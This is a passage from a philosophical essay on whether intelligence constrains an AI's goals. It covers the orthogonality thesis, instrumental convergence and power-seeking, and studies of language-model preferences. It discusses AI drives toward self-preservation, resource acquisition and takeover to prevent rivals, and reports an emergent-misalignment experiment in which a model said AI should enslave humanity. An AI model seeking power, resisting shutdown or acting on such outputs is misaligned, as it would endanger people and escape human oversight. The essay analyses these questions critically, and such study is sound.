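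*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, criticizes him for arguing only against an "overly strong claim". Someone could reject everything on his lists and still expect most intelligent agents to have similar goals. For example, perhaps nearly everyone who builds them will want them to be harmless and will find this no harder to achieve than anything else. The essay warns that people read about the mere possibility of dangerous machines and conclude that such machines are likely.

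That is a fair complaint about how people use the thesis, but not an objection to the thesis itself, which is only about what is possible. To refute the claim that no intelligent agent could want only paperclips, Armstrong needs to describe only one that could, however unusual.

The essay's more damaging point is that there might be a law we don't know of that connects intelligence with particular goals. The law of gravity would have looked wildly improbable to anyone who guessed at it before its discovery. Armstrong's oracle makes such a law hard to believe, but the example assumes that someone could build an oracle and join it to any agent they liked. Armstrong says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could build.

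### Would a superintelligence know what is right and do it?

One such connection might come from morality. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers it in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and again two years later. It needs three assumptions:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knew them would act on them.
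4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of the first three the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but accepts that if it were, it would defeat his defence of Bostrom. A sufficiently intelligent agent 2 would then stop treating paperclip production as its only goal, unless morality required paperclips. The Tall Order contradicts the orthogonality thesis without changing what "intelligence" means.

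Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, all paths end at the same point. He notes that there could also be a limited number of points where a path could end.

Dung replies to a version of the argument in which step 3 is strong internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate. He grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks it helps no more with a superintelligence than with the professor who writes excellent ethics papers and ignores them. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude only that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

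His reply suggests "know" has two meanings in the argument. If knowing that killing is wrong just means being able to say correctly which actions are wrong and why, then a superintelligence would probably know it, but might not care. If knowing it includes being motivated, then anyone who knows it will care, but we have no reason to think intelligence alone would produce this kind of knowledge. Step 2 is plausible on the first meaning, and step 3 is plausible on the second.

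A superintelligence without the second kind of knowledge could predict everything that someone with that knowledge could predict, including what people would say about right and wrong, so it would be no less intelligent in Bostrom's sense. A realist could answer that it would be missing part of reality and so would be less than perfectly intelligent, and perhaps in some sense it would be.

### Do intelligent agents tend towards true moral beliefs?

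The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a more cautious argument from moral realism, which deals in tendencies:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Greater intelligence tends to cause agents to have more true beliefs.
3. So it tends to cause them to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a good reason not to do it and motivates people not to.
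5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which will probably be true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

Someone might object to step 3 that an agent could reason well about machines but badly about morality. A realist can reply that skill at reasoning in one area usually carries over to others. For example, a mathematician who is good at algebra can generally learn geometry. A brilliant astronomer could believe in astrology, but we don't expect many to.

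This point is reasonable if morality is like geometry. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs from shared premises, and Street's Caligula shares hardly any premises about value with the rest of us. Better reasoning might only help him work out more thoroughly what his own values imply. The realist needs to explain how intelligence would lead Caligula to different premises.

Step 4 has the same difficulty as the Tall Order, and the essay accepts that a strong externalist could reject it. One reader commented that believing an action is wrong under an objectively privileged system is far from deciding not to do it. Another doubted that several tendencies, each possibly weak, could support the conclusion that superintelligent agents will *probably* be moral.

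The essay argues against Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. Despite its title, it doesn't deny the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it. It concedes that the argument doesn't work against the weaker claim that at least one possible agent maximises paperclips.

### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon don't deny Bostrom's thesis either, if "intelligence" means what he says it means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to its use in this argument:

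1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so we should expect a being with far more general intelligence to do so too. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

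The conclusion would follow if both premises were about instrumental intelligence. But Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would be so dangerous. A chess program considers only the moves on the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it could also win by taking over the electricity supply or killing its opponent. They ask why a machine that could think beyond the board in this way couldn't also wonder whether winning matters. Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose it would think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that it would think some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

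Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts, but that considering a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking one when everything else is equal, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe that it is.

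Müller and Cannon presumably don't mean that by "better", so Häggström also considers the case where the machine uses moral words as we might. Killing everyone would then be bad because it would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could agree that it would be bad in this sense and still not care, because it cares only about Go.

There is also a reason for the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. Thinking about the electricity supply helps the machine win, whereas giving up the goal of winning usually doesn't. Dung gives the example of someone whose goal is for his football team to win. Changing that goal would make the team less likely to win, since he might end up playing for the other side. So a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its final goal but have no motive to change it.

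Müller and Cannon's own comparison between a foot soldier and a general illustrates this. The soldier follows orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Her greater flexibility helps her win the war, but it doesn't require her to ask whether the war is worth winning.

### Could a paperclip maximiser change its mind?

Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes ask that kind of question and change their goals as a result. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't likewise see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal, and that its final goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

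This has the same fault as Fehige's reading of the politician's change of heart: it rules out by definition that anyone could change a terminal goal by recognising a better one. Häggström later admitted that his answer was somewhat circular, because it assumed that an agent can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

He also describes a case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal willingly. A more powerful machine captures it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy it and every paperclip in sight if it refuses, but if it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Like Schmidtz's Kate, it acquires a new terminal goal because doing so serves a goal it already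 has.

Müller and Cannon might say that people don't need threats to revise their goals. But that some people revise their goals doesn't show that every general intelligence would, let alone that all of them would end up with good ones. Dung suggests that people may not revise their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that a machine's goal might be more like one of these.

Müller and Cannon could define "general intelligence" to include the ability to recognise bad goals and the willingness to drop them. Agent 2 would then not count as generally intelligent, but it could still be better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion while wanting only paperclips.

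### Must an agent learn what its goal is?

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) thinks Bostrom is wrong to treat having a goal and reasoning about it as separate. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, he points out that "maximise paperclips" is a much vaguer goal than it looks. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips that are only twenty nanometres long or so flimsy that they would snap when used. If a paperclip has to be useful, a machine can't turn all the world's people and paper into paperclips, because nobody would be left to use them and there would be no paper to clip. No programmer could settle every such case in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

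That seems impossible for a final goal. If the machine changes its goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes that the machine use coherence as its standard, looking for the version of the goal that best fits its beliefs and other goals. The woman who wanted an interesting holiday settled on a month in Bologna in this way. Coherence can guide her choice without being one of the things she wants.

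Petersen then argues that looking for coherence would make the machine ethical. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine's goals have to fit with those of its future selves, because they will carry out its plans.
2. Software can copy itself and change, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future self and a separate descendant that shares its goals.
3. Just as the machine directs its descendants towards its own goals, its designers directed it towards theirs. So their goals are relevant to what its own goal is.
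4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people, either.
5. So the machine will try to find a goal that fits with everybody's, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Steps 1 and 3 aren't as alike as Petersen suggests. The machine has a reason to make its descendants share its goals, because they will then help achieve those goals. It has no such reason to share its designers' goals. A woman who inherits her father's bookshop may know exactly what he wanted it to be and still turn it into a bar. If she had trouble deciding what to do with it, she could consult his wishes, but she could also consult her own tastes.

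Similarly, a machine that wasn't sure whether staples counted as paperclips could ask what its designers would have said, or it could simply decide that they counted. As John's desserts showed, there is usually more than one way to make a set of preferences coherent. Two people's goals can also differ without a sharp line between them, as a village and a city do.

Petersen doesn't claim that his argument covers every possible agent. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and acknowledges that a superintelligence with a simple enough goal wouldn't need to learn what that goal was. Someone might be able to specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that there was no question about what counted as one. If agent 2 wanted as many of those paperclips as possible, it would have nothing to ask its designers.

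## Does greater intelligence make some terminal goals more likely?

Even if Bostrom is right that almost any terminal goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence, some combinations might be far more common than others, just as men two metres tall could have tiny feet but rarely do.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a small online poll in which 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is possible. The samples are tiny, but the confusion matters because the possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show that we can learn nothing about an agent's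 goals from its intelligence.

Intelligence and goals might be related in several ways. The same essay suggests that predicting social behaviour may be much harder without some real sense of social responsibility. The easiest way to build an intelligent machine may also be to copy an evolved brain, which would mean copying its motives too. Bostrom himself thought a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build into a machine than human values, which would also make some goals more likely than others.

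### The strong orthogonality thesis

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article edited by Yudkowsky, states the strong form of the thesis as the claim that an intelligent agent with an odd goal need not be any more complicated, inefficient or confused than the goal itself requires. This claim about difficulty is stronger than saying that a clever paperclip maximiser is possible, but weaker than saying that goals and intelligence are unrelated.

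The article explains this with aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. The strong thesis implies that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be if we were paid. (Some goals would defeat both of us. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, for any fee.)

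The strong thesis would be false if any agent able to think clearly about itself would see that paperclips are pointless and lose interest in them. A paperclip maximiser would then have to be bad at thinking about itself, which would limit its intelligence. People making paperclips for the aliens would not have this limitation, since they would know exactly why they were making them.

Arbital also argues that a paperclip maximiser would not need curiosity to be a good scientist. An agent that never studied electromagnetism for fun might seem unlikely to invent the electric motor. But if we can see that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, an intelligent agent could see it too. Curious people do make useful discoveries that nobody could have predicted, but the agent could know this as well as we do and set aside time for research with no obvious use.

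The strong thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally common. A cook can make mustard ice cream as easily as vanilla, but most shops sell vanilla because customers want it. Similarly, paperclip maximisers could be easy to build but very rare, because nobody wants one.

### What nearly every agent would want as a means

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some "drives". Bostrom developed this idea, called instrumental convergence, in 2012. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips can both achieve more if they stay in existence, acquire resources and learn about the world. Each also has a reason to protect its terminal goal, as Dung's football supporter did.

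Exceptions are easy to find. An agent that wants to be destroyed, for example, has no use for a long life. So the claim has to be that most agents would want these things in most situations, and "most" needs a definition.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers this by imagining an agent with randomly generated goals. It chooses whatever maximises its expected utility, is certain that its goals won't change, and picks at random when two options are equally good. There is a finite number of possible outcomes, at least three, and each has a utility between 0 and 1. Tarsney makes only three assumptions about where these utilities come from:

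- Any assignment of utilities is as likely as the same assignment with the outcomes swapped round, so no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite.
- Every region of possible utility assignments has some chance of containing the agent's.
- The agent is almost certain not to give every outcome the same utility, since it would then have no goal.

He then defines power by what an agent can bring about. A position is a set of lotteries the agent could choose between, and a larger set gives more power.

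There are several ways for one set to be larger. The simplest is for it to contain everything in the other and something else besides. Suppose an agent can walk to a station with trains only to Lisbon, or to one with trains to both Lisbon and Madrid, and that it isn't indifferent between the two cities. Half of all random agents prefer Madrid, so they go to the bigger station. The other half prefer Lisbon, which they can reach from either, so they toss a coin. The chance that a random agent goes to the bigger station is therefore

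1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose the larger set in cases like this. He also proves a stronger result for positions that expand an agent's options in every direction, so that it can get slightly more of whatever it wants. A random agent chooses such a position with probability 1, and would even take a small risk to reach it.

Most choices aren't like this, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Suppose one station has trains to Lisbon and the other to Madrid and Paris. If the agent ranks the three cities without ties, Lisbon is its favourite with probability 1/3, so it goes to the second station with probability 2/3.

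But having more options doesn't always make a station more likely to be chosen. Suppose the first station sells a mystery ticket with a 1/2 chance of Lisbon, 1/3 of Madrid and 1/6 of Paris. The second sells one kind of ticket with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the same cities, and another with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers Lisbon to Madrid goes to the first station, and one that prefers Madrid goes to the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either. Tarsney shows that the second station would regain its advantage if its set of lotteries were large enough to surround a copy of the first station's with the cities relabelled.

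His last result is that no ranking of all possible positions by power predicts what random agents will tend to choose in every case. Suppose there are three cities. One position lets an agent rule out a city and gives the other two equal odds, while another lets it raise one city's chance to 3/5 and leaves the rest at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please and dislikes only one city does better in the first position, but an agent that is hard to please and likes only one city does better in the second.

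| | Expected utility of ruling out one city | Expected utility of favouring one city |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first agent would rather rule a city out and the second would rather favour one. Tarsney's three assumptions don't determine which kind of agent is more common, so we can't infer from them which position a random agent will probably choose.

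### How much these results predict

If an agent could always do nothing, surviving would give it every option that being destroyed would, and usually more. Tarsney therefore thinks his results support the claim that most agents would want to survive. They also support the claim that most agents would want information, because an agent can always ignore free information. The case for wanting money or computing power is weaker, since it assumes that these help with every goal.

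The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warned that some claims of this kind are true by definition. If "power" means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then every agent has a use for it. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary. But he defines power without reference to what the agent wants, so he has to prove that agents tend to choose it.

Tarsney thinks the results are most useful for predicting what an agent would do if it had a good chance of gaining something close to absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent would find this tempting unless trying to get it had serious downsides or the agent was already doing well. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, the results may predict very little. An agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake,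 which the model leaves out. Tarsney doesn't claim that engineers will give real machines anything like random goals.

Even the strongest of his results doesn't give agents a shared terminal goal. The agents at the stations assign utility to cities, not to having a choice of trains. If a reliable driver offered one of them a lift straight to Madrid, its favourite, it would gain nothing by keeping its other options. Two agents might both spend a thousand years accumulating resources, then one might use them to find a cure and the other to make paperclips. Convergence makes it easier to predict agents' intermediate steps, but not their terminal goals.

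### Can intelligence become its own goal?

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks the instrumental goals that intelligent agents share are the only terminal goals. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his essay "Against Orthogonality", which points out that even defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that some values are "immanent to advanced intelligence", such as Omohundro's drives. Land argues that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He expects intelligence to pursue its own improvement above all, because an agent that does this will outcompete one held back by some other goal.

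Besides Bostrom, opponents of Land's position include the neorationalists, philosophers described in the book chapter *Artificial Will*. They think a true intelligence must be able to keep reshaping its own goals. They disagree with the orthogonality thesis in other ways, but they also deny that any basic drives belong to the essence of intelligence.

Land is partly right about nature, as the human liking for sweetness illustrates, and curiosity probably has a similar history. But sex and friendship also became ends in this way, so the process produces many terminal goals and gives no reason to think that only one will last.

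An April 2026 version of Land's argument makes this last step depend on competition. It concedes that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, and claims only that agents with such goals would tend to lose to others. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Highly capable agents will have to survive, improve themselves and compete in complicated environments.
2. As an agent learns more, its picture of the world changes, and it has to keep working out what its old goal means in terms of the new picture.
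3. An agent that wants paperclips pays this cost forever, whereas one that wants to become more intelligent pays much less, because its goal is also what makes it successful.
4. So competition will favour agents that want intelligence for its own sake.

Critics of the argument replied that a paperclip maximiser can also pursue intelligence, as a means. Suppose it improves itself for billions of years and starts making paperclips only when the universe is about to end. Until then it might behave just like an agent that valued intelligence for itself, so competition would barely favour one over the other. Step 3 works only if remembering what a paperclip is takes enough resources to matter, and nobody has measured how much it takes. For an agent capable of running a solar system, the amount might be trivial.

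An agent with an odd goal could also end the competition early by gaining control over everything and preventing rivals from appearing. The argument's author accepts that this is the most serious objection, but answers that control is difficult because the agent would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for surprises. The British Empire, for example, declined even though it was very inventive at its height. Even so, an agent without rivals needs only enough intelligence to stay in charge, and can devote whatever is left to making paperclips.

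An agent clever enough to take over the world might notice, as the argument suggests, that its goal was an accident of its training. But this alone would give it no more reason to change that goal than the father had to stop loving his son when he learned why he loved him.

Even if competition favours agents that value intelligence, it doesn't follow that any agent came to value intelligence by becoming more intelligent. Similarly, if only ruthless people become rich in a society, its millionaires will be ruthless, but money may not have made them ruthless.

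### The obliqueness thesis

The researcher Jessica Taylor takes a position between Land's and the strong orthogonality thesis. She rejects the view that all agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent, but she also doubts that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which do not change. Under her "obliqueness thesis", many parts of an agent mix beliefs and values, and these parts change as the agent learns without converging on a single endpoint.

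One of her arguments is that intelligence tends to make preferences more consistent. An agent of limited intelligence can't calculate the expected utility of everything it might do, so its preferences will usually be somewhat inconsistent. A more intelligent agent will tend to remove the inconsistencies, partly because other agents could exploit them. If so, intelligence changes what agents want. But there is usually more than one way to make preferences consistent, as with John's desserts, so this argument doesn't show that intelligent agents will have the same goals.

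Another argument is that an agent's choices don't reveal where its beliefs stop and its values begin. Suppose a woman deciding what to do tomorrow thinks the chance of rain is 1/3. The expected utility of any plan is

1/3 × (its utility if it rains) + 2/3 × (its utility if it's dry).

Her brother thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, but cares half as much as she does about how things go if it rains. For him, the expected utility of the same plan is

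1/4 × (her utility if it rains) + 1/2 × (her utility if it's dry),

which is exactly three quarters of hers. They therefore rank every plan in the same way, and nobody could tell from their choices that they disagree about the weather. Taylor infers that if an agent's beliefs change as it becomes more intelligent, we shouldn't be confident that its values don't.

The example does show that we can't infer an agent's values from its behaviour alone. But the siblings still have different beliefs and values. A weather forecast could correct his belief, and so change some of his choices, without making him care more about rainy days. So the argument makes it harder to know whether a goal has survived an increase in intelligence, but gives little reason to think that it hasn't.

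Taylor's argument from changes in how agents understand the world seems stronger. People express their goals in terms of what they think exists. If a man's terminal goal is to preserve the vital spirit in his body, and he learns enough biology to see that there is no such thing, he can't pursue that goal as before. He might decide that he wanted to stay alive, to stay conscious, or just to stay warm. If more intelligent agents revise their picture of the world more often, their goals will tend to change too, and goals that refer to things that don't exist will become less common.

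Someone could still try in good faith to keep wanting what he wanted before. Paperclips, unlike vital spirits, exist, and a physicist who knows that a paperclip is a cloud of particles can still count the ones on her desk. The man's case also shows why such changes needn't lead everyone to the same goal, since biology doesn't determine which of the three he should choose.

The strong orthogonality thesis may still hold if it is only about what a designer with a deep understanding of minds could build. Such a designer could perhaps define "paperclip" in terms of the best physics from the start. Taylor's thesis is more relevant to minds that nobody designs in detail, such as those that evolve or learn from data.

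### Learning about morality and learning about everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason to expect intelligent agents to develop some concern for others. In *Moral Learning* (2017), he argues that people can learn about morality with the general abilities they use to learn about everything else, so they don't need a special moral faculty. He compares this to navigation, in which animals build mental maps that represent places independently of the animal's own position. He cites evidence that infants likewise form a picture of how people treat each other, not only of how people treat the infant. For example, a baby who watches one puppet help another and a third get in the way may prefer the helper, although none of the puppets has done anything to the baby.

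If he is right, an agent that is good at learning in general should also be good at learning what helps and harms others. A brilliant agent would therefore be less likely to be ignorant about morality. This doesn't show that the agent would care, since a confidence trickster also needs an excellent understanding of what his victims hope for and fear.

Railton argues that people understand others partly by simulating their feelings, using the same emotional system that makes their own feelings matter to them. Imagining another person's pain in this way is already slightly distressing, which may explain why most people who understand others well also have some sympathy for them. But this explanation depends on how humans happen to model each other. A machine might predict pain without simulating it, as it predicts the weather. Even in humans, simulation may not be enough to produce sympathy,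 since torturers may simulate their victims' feelings very well.

### Does intelligence need values in order to work?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence requires values, because they determine what an agent pays attention to. When an animal looks around, it picks out dangers and food and ignores most of the background. A berry's bitter taste is both an unpleasant sensation and an implicit prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. He concludes that in evolved creatures, knowledge and values developed together and can't be separated.

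Heylighen thinks any intelligence that has to deal with the real world needs many values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are around 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible games. No computer could examine them all. The real world offers far more possibilities, and an agent whose only goal was to make paperclips would never finish working out how each one affected the number of paperclips. This is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. Heylighen thinks people avoid it because their many values, which are often inconsistent, direct their attention to whatever has mattered in similar situations. He concludes that obsession with a single goal would make an agent less intelligent.

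Chess is an awkward example for him. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and their only goal, if they have goals at all, is to win. They use rough estimates of which positions are promising rather than examining every possible game, and everything in those estimates is there because it helps them win. This suggests that an agent does need a sense of what is relevant, but that a single goal can shape that sense, so a paperclip maximiser might learn to notice wire and ignore sunsets.

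Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules, while real environments change too much for estimates based on one goal to be reliable. That is a reason to expect successful agents to have flexible habits of attention, but it is less clear that these habits must be terminal goals. For example, a surgeon pays close attention to a patient's blood pressure without wanting it to be any particular number for its own sake.

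Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to continue text that people have written. If the text begins "Killing innocent people is", a model is much more likely to continue with "wrong" than with a recommendation, because people usually do. So Heylighen thinks that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using people as raw material.

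### Evidence from trained systems

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. Then they looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce its choices, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did in theory. They compared the results with each model's score on a standard test of general knowledge.

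More capable models made choices that fitted a set of utilities better and were less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of choices tested formed a circle like John's. The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. Developers would not have wanted some of these shared preferences. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued the lives of people from some countries more than others.

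This seems to be evidence that intelligence makes goals both more coherent and more similar, but a slight tendency may look like a preference when a model has to choose between two outcomes and has no option to answer that it is indifferent. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers present a question can greatly change the cultural values that a model seems to have. Even stable answers to a questionnaire don't show that a model has any terminal goals.

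The second line of research is about how easily a model's apparent values change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the training with examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's apparent deception of the user seems to have mattered, since the flawed code alone didn't cause the effect.

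These results fit Taylor's thesis better than the view that a model's goal is separate from the rest of what it learns, because training on one narrow skill affected what the model said about politics and people. They also count against Heylighen's confidence that harmful suggestions have practically no chance of appearing. Models learn from text about villains as well as from text that condemns them.

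But these results don't suggest that intelligence favours good goals, or any others. The model with the extra training still answered most questions normally and hadn't become stupid. Researchers at OpenAI reported later in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the effect. If a little training can make the same system behave well or badly, its level of intelligence can't determine its apparent values.

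### Why shared training data matters

Similar training data is a simpler explanation than intelligence for the results on similar preferences. Companies train their models on much the same human writing, largely from the internet, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that this overlap probably explains why the models' utilities converge.

Suppose a hundred students learn history from one textbook, and the textbook has the wrong date for a battle. The best students will agree with each other more than the worst, because they remember the book better, but they will all give the wrong date, so their agreement is evidence of what was in the book. Similarly, more capable language models may have more similar preferences because they are better at reproducing the preferences in their training data. Companies also train their models further to be helpful and inoffensive, often by similar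 methods, which would make the models still more alike.

The experiment with insecure code has the same limitation. In human writing, people who secretly sabotage other people's computers tend to be hostile in other ways. A model that has learned this association may generalise from insecure code to bad intentions, whereas an equally intelligent system that had never read human writing might learn only to write insecure code.

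To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers would have to vary training data and capability separately. They could train two series of models, each ranging from weak to strong, on text by writers with different values. If the strongest models in both series ended up with the same preferences, that would be some evidence that intelligence favours those preferences. If the two series grew further apart as they became more capable, that would suggest that intelligence mainly helps a model learn whatever values its data contain.
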